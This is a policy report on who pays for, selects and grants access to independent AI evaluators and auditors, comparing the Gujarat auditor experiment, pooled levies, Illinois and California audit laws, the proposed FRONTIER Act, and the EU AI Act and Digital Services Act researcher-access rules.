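Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

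The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between plants). The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

### How much of Gujarat carries over to AI

The same basic conflict of interest exists in AI. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, just as a Gujarati plant chose and paid its auditor. If anything, the pressure to please the client is greater in AI because there are few developers. An auditor who offended one plant in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others, while an evaluator who offends one large AI developer may lose a substantial part of the market.

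Random assignment is harder. Brundage and colleagues describe a small group of private evaluators, many of which specialize in particular risks. A fund could draw lots among the evaluators qualified for each subject, since an expert on viruses can't stand in for an expert on deceptive models. If only one or two were qualified, the lottery would achieve little until others entered the field.

An engineer can re-check a chimney's emissions with the same instrument and against the same legal limit. Re-checking an AI evaluation is harder because the model may have changed since the first test, and evaluators often disagree about how hard to push it or what counts as a failure. Developers could make re-checks possible by keeping a copy of each version they submit for assessment, along with the evaluator's prompts and settings. A second team could then repeat a sample of the tests. This would catch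 invented or careless results more easily than it would catch a report that leaves out an awkward subject.

Another difference is that auditors in Gujarat could measure the smoke themselves, while an AI evaluator sees only the models and records the developer provides, no matter who pays.

The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. The plants faced a clear legal limit and a regulator that could shut them down, but the law sets no comparable limit for most AI risks. An honest report might still influence a developer's customers, investors or staff, but the developer wouldn't face the pressure that probably changed the plants' behavior.

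The Gujarat experiment also introduced its main reforms together, so its results don't show how much central payment would have achieved alone. The bond-rating evidence suggests that payment matters, but auditors who received fixed fees from a pool and never faced a re-check might have done less work. An AI fund that cites the experiment as support should therefore include independent selection and re-checks, as well as changing who pays the evaluators.

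### Who collects, who assigns and who sets the price

When a developer hires an evaluator now, it chooses the evaluator, negotiates the price and pays. A pooled fund separates these three powers, but taking away only one may not help much. If developers paid into a common fund but could still choose their own evaluators, evaluators would still compete to please them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would set the requirements for assessors, select them and pay them. Developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the 2025 spending levels the proposal cites, and donors could add to this. Assessors would have to move to another developer after a set period. The proposal takes inspiration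 from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

The proposal would start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the largest developers created. This is the quickest way to raise money because the forum has already run a smaller fund for safety research. But voluntary contributors can leave after a bad report, so the people running the fund might start to avoid upsetting them. Basing the charge on capital spending is also awkward, because a developer that owns its data centers would pay much more than one that rents the same computing power from a cloud company.

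A compulsory levy is harder to avoid. The United States has used one to fund oversight of financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse. Listed companies pay the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) an annual fee in proportion to their market value, though the smallest pay nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, which was about $400 million for 2025. The board has little trouble collecting the fee because an auditor can't give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its payment is overdue.

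This levy pays the people who inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although a board committee makes the choice rather than the managers. In 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed had too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The inspectors deliberately look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, paying for an overseer hasn't solved the problem of clients choosing their own auditors.

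The PCAOB's fines fund scholarships for accounting students. This arrangement is worth copying, because an overseer that kept its fines would profit from finding violations. But a levy can't protect an overseer from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the Senate dropped the provision.

#### The European supervisory fee

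The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The Commission estimates the cost for the coming year and divides it among the platforms, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. For 2023 the total was about €45 million. As in the United States, the levy pays for official supervision, and platforms separately hire and pay their own auditors.

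Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on those fees because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves. The law required it to do so in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court left the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could follow the correct procedure.

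The companies were still bound by the principle of paying for supervision, but they showed that a fairly technical mistake can disrupt a levy. An AI law should itself set out the formula, name the data that companies must supply and provide a way to correct a bill without suspending the whole fund.

Meta also complained that companies with no profits paid nothing, which left the others to cover their share. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where a developer can lose billions of dollars on computing while millions of people use its models. If a levy had a profit-based cap, that developer might pay nothing toward testing them.

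| System | Who pays in | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who sets the price of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | The developer | The developer | The two companies |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | A lottery | The researchers |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | Developers and donors | The fund | The fund, as the buyer |
| PCAOB levy | Listed companies, by market value, for oversight only | A committee of the company's board | The company and its auditor |
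| EU platform fee | The largest platforms, mainly by number of users, for supervision only | The platform | The platform and its auditor |

A fund that pays evaluators could publish a fixed fee for each kind of assessment, based on the staff and computing it requires, and review the fee every year. Evaluators could then compete on quality. Competitive bidding would reward whoever promised the quickest test, and letting developers negotiate the price would give them back their influence over evaluators. The fund should pay the fee for any report that meets its standards, whatever the conclusion.

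### An invented levy

Suppose a fund wants to pay for 40 assessments a year at $150,000 each, which is what the nonprofit's investigation cost in the invented case. It would need $6 million a year from five developers, and could charge them equally or according to revenue.

| Developer | Share of combined revenue | Equal split | Split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $1,200,000 | $3,000,000 |
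| B | 30% | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| C | 10% | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| D | 7% | $1,200,000 | $420,000 |
| E | 3% | $1,200,000 | $180,000 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **$6,000,000** | **$6,000,000** |

An equal split is simple and gives the developers little to argue about. If the fund assessed each developer eight times, each would also pay what its own assessments cost. But E would pay nearly seven times as much as under the revenue split. That could discourage new companies from entering the market, and A might support the levy for that reason.

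Splitting the levy by revenue is fairer to small developers, but someone has to define revenue. Using a conglomerate's total revenue would charge it for advertising or phone sales unrelated to AI. Counting only AI revenue would give it a reason to report its AI features as free additions to other products. The amount of computing a developer uses for training might measure risk better, but outsiders would have trouble checking it. For a levy this small, revenue from a short list of AI products would be accurate enough.

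The splits also differ in how much influence they give the largest contributor. If A supplies half the money, the fund's managers may hesitate to assign a demanding evaluator to A. The fund could reduce this influence by collecting the whole year's money before announcing any assignments and by giving contributors no vote on them.

A worse problem with the voluntary version is that a developer can leave after an unfavorable report. Suppose A does, and the fund keeps its eight assessments of each remaining developer. Those 32 assessments cost $4.8 million, so B, C, D and E would each have to pay 60% more under the revenue split. That would give them a good reason to leave too, and the public would lose the assessments of A, the largest developer. A legal duty to pay would prevent this.

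Re-checks would add little to the total cost. If a second evaluator repeated parts of eight assessments for $50,000 each, the total would rise by $400,000 to $6.4 million, of which A would pay $3.2 million and E $192,000. Deeper assessments would cost much more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest full audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so 40 audits would cost $12 million to $24 million.

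Even the upper figure is small compared with the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture, so the developers could easily afford a levy. Persuading them to give up the choice of who examines them would be harder.

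## Who qualifies under the laws on AI audits and researcher access?

Under most of these laws, an outsider qualifies only if a developer hires them or a government appoints them. Illinois will make the largest AI developers pay for an independent audit every year, but each developer picks its own auditor. California has written rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for a company's internal data on their own initiative, and it has the most detailed public-benefit test. But that law covers large online platforms and search engines, so it applies to AI chatbots only in some cases.

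### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for ensuring compliance.

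Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few organizations meet both requirements. An accounting firm knows the standards but may never have tested a model, while an evaluator such as METR tests models but may never have worked under auditing standards. An accounting firm that hired experienced evaluators would probably find it easiest to qualify.

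Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Owning shares would clearly count as such an interest, but an ordinary audit fee can't, since the law requires the developer to retain the auditor. A commercial partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture is harder to classify, because each company expects to profit from the other's work without necessarily owning a stake in the other.

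The auditor gets much better access than any outside researcher can demand. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. In return, the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a high-level summary within 30 days after the developer receives the report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

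The law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. According to Crowell & Moring, auditors examine the model's risks and the measures against them, whereas Skadden and Wilson Sonsini say auditors check whether the developer followed the law. The second kind of audit is much narrower. A developer that promised only weak tests and carried them out could pass without the auditor ever running the model.

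### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who sell certain AI audits, and SB 813 creates a state designation for auditors with proven expertise.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor is someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so academics who test a chatbot for their own research don't need to register.

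Registration itself is easy. Auditors pay an annual fee that covers the state's costs, list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit the procedure they use. The agency doesn't examine their skill before adding them to the registry, and it must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement. The stricter requirements apply when auditors do the work:

- They can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit is allowed.
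- They can't evaluate their own work, such as a safeguard they designed for the developer.
- Nobody can work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody on the team can seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit.
- The team as a whole must have the skills that the audit requires.

An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them apply the day after they finish. Legislators should have kept the 12-month wait, because it discourages lenient audits.

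The audit report goes to the company that commissioned it. It must list any serious gaps in access and anything within scope that the auditor couldn't assess, which would help readers judge the conclusions. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so the public can learn who the auditors are and how they claim to work, but not what they found.

SB 813 sets stricter requirements for auditors, but participation is optional. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for becoming an independent verification organization, an auditor the state recognizes as able to assess AI risks. Companies, nonprofits and academic institutions can apply. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications, methods and metrics. The agency must consider whether they are free from the assessed company's control and whether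 their financial relationships could affect their judgment. They can accept payment at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

SB 813 also doesn't give verifiers a right to enter a company or see its files. No developer has to commission an evaluation, though the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, described the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence". Late amendments, dated August 24, made clear that audits were optional and removed a planned standards commission. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed these changes but still considered a state framework premature.

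Designated verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence, but they don't have to report what they found at any company. The designation may help customers tell a serious auditor from a poor one, but it won't give outsiders any new safety information unless a developer agrees to an assessment and publishes it.

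### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than either state and impose two kinds of review, depending on the developer's size.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
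| Review | Annual compliance audit | The compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

The rules for the compliance audit resemble Illinois's. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor must be competent in frontier safety, and payment can't depend on the outcome. The auditor can see unredacted records and speak to staff, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

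The assessment by a licensed verifier would matter more, because the verifier could conclude that a developer had followed its rules but that the rules were too weak. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the developer they assess, and report their sources of funding. Verifiers would assess models the developer used internally as well as those it released, and write a report at least every six months.

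Independence from the industry will be difficult to define. The bill requires each very large developer to retain a verifier, which implies that the developer pays, but the verification section sets no payment terms. If fees counted against independence, no verifier could keep its license for long, but if they didn't, a firm could earn all its income from AI developers and still call itself independent. The regulations could solve this by limiting the share of a verifier's income from any one developer, or by using a pooled fund.

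Verifiers would have strong reasons to report problems. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and given adequate advice that the developer ignored. Licensed verifiers would have immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct. That immunity wouldn't protect them if a developer sued over an honest report, which is the risk Brundage and colleagues raised.

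The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but the verifier and the public could not. A researcher who thought a redaction was excessive would therefore have to persuade one of those officials to request a review. Reports and supporting material submitted to the Under Secretary through this process would be exempt from FOIA.

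Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was referred to two House committees the same day, which is the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the AI whistleblower bill, it will expire when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes first. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is likely to take over the main committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their authority over it. Lau and colleagues also expect that states may act faster than Congress.

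### Experts and evaluators under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this if a developer's documents aren't enough to judge the developer's compliance, or to investigate serious risks from the most capable models.

The experts must have technical expertise in AI, be able to work carefully and objectively, and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The independence requirement is stricter than the Illinois rule, which concerns only the developer under audit. The Commission can request access, including to source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

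Researchers can't start an Article 92 evaluation. They can apply to join the scientific panel that advises the Commission. The panel can alert the Commission to a risk, but the Commission decides whether to investigate and which experts to appoint. Confidentiality rules apply to what the experts see, and Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish their findings.

The Code of Practice that accompanies the act is more useful to evaluators who want to publish. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act's rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluation rules.

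Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model with systemic risk before they release it. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience with model evaluations, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. Developers can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Because few evaluators are available, the second exception could excuse many developers for now.

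The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written-out reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

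This combines free access with both of the safe harbors that Longpre and his co-authors proposed in 2024, but only for the evaluators a developer accepts. Its weakness is that the developer writes the selection criteria. A developer that required five years of experience with confidential models would exclude nearly everyone who hadn't already worked for a developer.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

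Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from online platforms and search engines above the act's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. They can get publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the company. For internal data, they must first become "vetted researchers", and a regulator then orders the company to provide it.

#### The test for internal data

Applicants must meet every condition. They must belong to a research organization, which can be a university, a research institute or any other body whose main goal is scientific research. The organization must either be nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognizes. A company that has decisive influence over the organization can't get preferential access to the results. Civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research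 to support a public-interest mission. The organization doesn't have to be in the EU.

The researchers must also be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the study. A foundation grant doesn't disqualify them unless they hide it, but disclosing a payment doesn't make a commercial project independent. FOIA's fee-waiver test is less strict, since a requester can benefit commercially as long as that isn't the main purpose of the request.

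The research must help detect and understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or judge whether the company's measures against those risks work. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children or mental well-being. A study of whether a platform's recommendations promote eating disorders would easily qualify, but one that compared two platforms' advertising prices for a client wouldn't.

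Applicants must explain why they need each kind of data and why they need it for the period they request, so a broad request for "all safety records" would almost certainly fail. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and protect personal information, and commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time. A report behind a journal's paywall wouldn't be enough unless the researchers also posted a free version.

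Article 40 requires applicants to prove that their research will benefit the public. The US audit laws treat checking a developer as a public benefit and require only that the auditor be competent and independent. Article 40 doesn't fund the research, so applicants need to find money before they know whether they will get the data.

#### From application to data

A university group that wants to know whether a chatbot inside a large social network encourages self-harm among teenagers can apply to the regulator in the EU country where the network has its European headquarters, often Ireland. The group can also apply through the regulator in its own country, which makes a first assessment. The regulator in the headquarters country has 80 working days to decide.

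The group could ask for a pseudonymous sample of conversations in which the network's filters detected self-harm, records of how moderators responded, and the results of tests run before the chatbot's launch. The EU's detailed rules mention tests of new features as an example of data researchers can request. Large platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers can see what exists.

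If the regulator approves, it sends the network a request. The network has 15 days to object, but only because it doesn't have the data or because access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, such as letting the researchers analyze conversations on a secure server instead of sending them copies. The regulator decides, so the network can't veto a study because it dislikes the question.

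This procedure addresses a problem with the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the developer decides who comes in and what they can investigate. But it is slow, since eighty working days is about four months, and a developer could replace the chatbot's model before the researchers saw any data.

#### Use and enforcement

It is too early to judge the vetting process from published research. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The first decisions weren't due until early 2026, so a four-month study based on them is unlikely to have been published before the middle of that year.

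Enforcement began with the right to public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public posts and its application process created unnecessary barriers. X had relied on a similar ban when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California. X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable information.

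Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about Germany's election, but later rejected the request. The election took place before the dispute was resolved. A right that takes months to enforce may be of little use for research on a specific event.

#### Does it cover AI chatbots?

Article 40 applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. A chatbot built into such a service can fall under the law as part of it. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding xAI's chatbot, Grok, to its network.

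A standalone chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, more than twice the threshold. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it and had not designated any other standalone chatbot.

Designating ChatGPT as a search engine would help people who study its effects on users, but would do less for researchers interested in an unreleased model that can design a pathogen or disable a monitor. Article 40 concerns risks from the design, operation and use of a service in the EU, and a model that a developer uses only in-house isn't yet part of such a service. A developer that sells only to businesses through an API might also never reach 45 million users, however capable its model is.

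### Three applicants

In this invented comparison, three applicants want to study the same chatbot in a large social network. The network's owner also developed the chatbot's model. The first applicant is a university group with a government grant. The second is a small for-profit evaluator that the developer would pay a fixed $150,000. The third is a researcher at a nonprofit institute whose grant comes from a rival AI developer, which can't edit or delay the results.

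| Rule | University group | Evaluator paid by the developer | Researcher funded by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Passes if it knows auditing standards and the developer hires it | Passes if neither owns part of the other | Passes the ownership rule, but the developer is unlikely to hire them |
| California registry (AB 1405) | Doesn't need to register for its own research | Passes if it didn't build the safeguards it checks | Probably fails the independence rule |
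| California designation (SB 813) | Can qualify | Can qualify, since market-rate fees are allowed | Depends on how the state treats the grant |
| FRONTIER Act license | Passes if it doesn't rely on industry money | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Can qualify if the Commission appoints it | Fails | Probably fails |
| EU Code of Practice | Passes if it has the skills and security | Likely to pass | Depends on the developer's criteria |
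| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Passes | Fails | Probably fails, but could argue its case |

#### The university group

The university group has the strongest case under Article 40 because it belongs to a research organization, has no commercial interest in the result, and studies a risk to children's health. Its most likely mistake is requesting too much data. If it requested every teenager's conversations for a year, the regulator would probably ask it to accept a smaller sample.

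The group would have more trouble becoming an Illinois auditor. It may know a lot about chatbots but nothing about auditing standards, and the university's endowment might own shares in the developer. Owning those shares directly could break the rule on financial interests, even if the researchers didn't know about them. The FRONTIER Act could cause a similar problem, because many computer science departments receive money from AI companies. The university would have to show that this money didn't compromise its independence from the industry.

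#### The evaluator paid by the developer

The paid evaluator clearly does not qualify under Article 40, because it is a for-profit company with a commercial interest in pleasing its client. If it became a nonprofit, it would pass the affiliation test but probably still fail the independence test if the developer paid for the study.

The audit laws in Illinois and California allow a developer to pay its auditor, and California adds that the fee alone doesn't impair independence. The evaluator would not qualify under AB 1405 if it had helped design the chatbot's self-harm filter, because it would be checking its own work. It could also be disqualified if the developer had invested in it. But none of the state rules described here would stop it from earning most of its income from one developer, unless its pay depended on the results or a regulator considered the relationship a conflict.

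#### The researcher funded by a rival

The rival's grant creates the most uncertainty. Article 40 requires independence from commercial interests, and a competitor would profit if the study damaged the social network. The researcher could reply that the rival has no control over the methods or publication. A regulator might accept that argument if the rival gave the institute a general grant, but probably not if the rival had suggested the subject.

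Illinois's ban on financial interests covers only ties between the auditor and the company under audit, so it doesn't address this conflict. AB 1405 is broader and covers any relationship that could reasonably impair objectivity, including one with a competitor. The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are stricter still, since both consider ties to the industry as a whole.

Excluding rivals' money altogether would be a mistake, because a competitor may fund an investigation that nobody else will pay for, and a finding can be correct even if it helps the funder. A stronger reason for caution than bias is that a rival could use confidential access to learn trade secrets. Regulators could reduce both risks by letting the researcher analyze the data on a secure server, requiring the institute to publish its grant agreement, and having someone without a financial interest check the main results.

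### Whom the rules leave out

People without an institution have the fewest options. An independent researcher such as Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned while he was investigating its image generator, couldn't become a vetted researcher unless a research organization took him on. Most newspaper journalists couldn't either, because their employers are businesses and their main work isn't scientific research. Nonprofits that don't qualify as research organizations can still get public data under Article 40, but public posts rarely reveal what a company knew about a fault.

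Article 40 also leaves out commercial evaluators that want to work independently. A for-profit lab that paid for a study itself and published it free of charge would not qualify unless it reinvested all its profits in research. This keeps companies from using the law for market research, but it also excludes some of the few people able to interpret the data.

A version of Article 40 for AI could cover developers whose models exceed a set level of capability or training computation, regardless of how many users they have. It could admit nonprofits, journalists and commercial evaluators that commit to publishing their results for free, and judge independence by who controls the study rather than by the applicant's legal form. Regulators would need AI experts to decide which requests were necessary, and research on dangerous subjects would need stricter security. A university group with no secure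 facilities should probably not receive a model that gives biological weapons advice, but it could test the model on the developer's premises.

The nonprofit in the invented case could register as an auditor in California or apply to become a verifier there, but neither status would require the developer to share its files. It could also apply to be one of the developer's outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice, which might let it test the model. It could request the incident report under Article 40 only if it qualified as a research organization and the fault involved a designated service in the EU. If the developer had used the model only internally, none of these rules would let the nonprofit demand the report.

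## Why would a developer cooperate?

A developer has reason to cooperate with outside evaluators when it expects refusing to do it more harm than sharing. Few laws entitle outsiders to safety information, so most of the pressure to share has to come from customers, insurers, investors and bad publicity. The 2026 incidents increased that pressure. Six companies have since promised outside audits in the White House Accord, but it lets each company decide how to carry them out.

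### Asking again after a bad report

An evaluator usually needs the developer's consent for each engagement, so it can lose access to the next model if it publishes an adverse report. A government agency, by contrast, has a legal duty to release the records that the law covers, and a judge can enforce that duty. A requester who wins can publish material that embarrasses the agency and still file another request.

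| | Public-records request | Evaluation by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Why the other side discloses | A legal duty | Its own interest, or a contract it chose to sign |
| Who settles a dispute | A judge | Often the developer |
| After an embarrassing result | The requester can ask again under the same rules | The developer can decline the next evaluation |
| What a wrongful refusal costs | A court order, and sometimes the requester's legal fees | Usually only bad publicity |

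Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that controlling access could give developers leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how relying on developers' invitations can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone for this to happen, and a records requester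 would not have the same reason to soften a report.

Evaluators also have some bargaining power, because few of them are credible and a developer that dropped METR just after a harsh report would look as if it had something to hide. A new, little-known evaluator has much less protection against being dropped.

### When silence looks bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument for why companies might disclose even bad news without a legal duty. The argument assumes that customers know the company has the information, and that the company can stay silent but can't lie.

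Suppose five developers sell similar models. A large customer would pay $50 million for the safest, $40 million for the next, and so on down to $10 million, but can't tell them apart. It therefore offers each developer the average, $30 million. The two safest developers publish their test results to get a better price. The average for the other three is now $20 million, so the third developer publishes as well. That leaves an average of $15 million, and the fourth publishes. The last developer has nothing to gain from publishing, but the customer can infer that it is the least safe because it hasn't published. Economists call this process unraveling.

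Unraveling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. If publishing costs each developer $12 million in staff time and lost secrets, only the two safest publish. The third would net $18 million by publishing ($30 million minus $12 million), but it gets $20 million by staying silent alongside the two worst. The customer then can't tell a mediocre model from a dangerous one.

The argument also fails if outsiders don't know what safety information a developer has. A customer who doesn't know whether the developer ran a test can infer little from its silence about the result. A developer that fears a bad result can also avoid running the test, so that it has no result to withhold.

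Even published results may not help careful developers if customers can't compare results across developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that evaluators design their studies differently because the field lacks technical standards. For example, a filter that stops 95% of weak attacks may look better than one that stops 80% of strong attacks, although the second could be much safer.

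Salad dressing sales offer a test of the theory that buyers assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. The economist Alan Mathios studied sales before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share once labels were required, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles. Voluntary disclosure should work less well for AI, because a model's tendency to deceive people is far harder to measure than fat.

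A public list of the tests each developer has run, even without the results, would show customers which results were missing. They could then ask, for example, why a developer had published its results on biology but not on deception.

### Legal duties and penalties

If developers have a legal duty to share information, customers don't need to interpret their silence, but a developer may still ignore the duty if the penalty is too small. Suppose a developer that cares only about its average financial result must decide whether to share its incident report and access to its model with the nonprofit in the invented case. Sharing would cost the developer $2 million after subtracting any benefits.

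| What the developer faces if it refuses | Expected cost that sharing avoids | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A certain penalty of $1 million | $1 million | Refuse |
| A 5% risk of losing $50 million, which sharing would remove | $2.5 million | Share |
| The same 5% risk, which sharing would only reduce to 2% | $1.5 million | Refuse |
| The $1 million penalty, and a risk that sharing would reduce from 5% to 2% | $2.5 million | Share |

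The certain penalty alone doesn't change the decision, because paying it costs $1 million less than sharing. A small risk of a large loss does change it, as long as the risk is above 4% and sharing reduces that risk. A developer that expects customers to leave whether or not it shares has no reason to bear the extra cost. The last row is encouraging for legislators, because a penalty that is too small alone can still affect the decision when combined with pressure from customers.

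California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which a large developer might treat as a business expense. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover that refused the European Commission access to a model could be fined up to €300 million, and even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €3 million. Managers may also obey a law that costs more to follow than to break, because they care about their reputations or think it is right.

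A duty to cooperate also protects cooperative developers from competitors that save money by refusing. This may be one reason Anthropic has asked for binding rules. In a June 2026 essay quoted in a California Assembly analysis of SB 813, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Anthropic already pays for outside evaluations, so a rule that made its rivals do the same would cost it relatively little.

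### Lighter liability for audited developers

Legislators can also reward developers who undergo audits by making them harder to sue. California considered a strong version of this protection in early drafts of SB 813, the law on state-designated verifiers, but later abandoned most of it.

The 2025 drafts would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. At first, a developer could have defeated a claim for personal injury or property damage by proving, as an affirmative defense, that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury noted an exception for harm from intentional misconduct.

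Legislators then replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. To win, an injured person would have needed evidence strong enough to overcome that presumption. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill 10–0, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis. The bill stalled when a committee held it on May 23, 2025, according to BillTrack50.

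The version that became law in September 2026 keeps very little of the idea. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text on CalMatters. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This reward is modest because a developer could probably have offered a good audit as evidence of care anyway.

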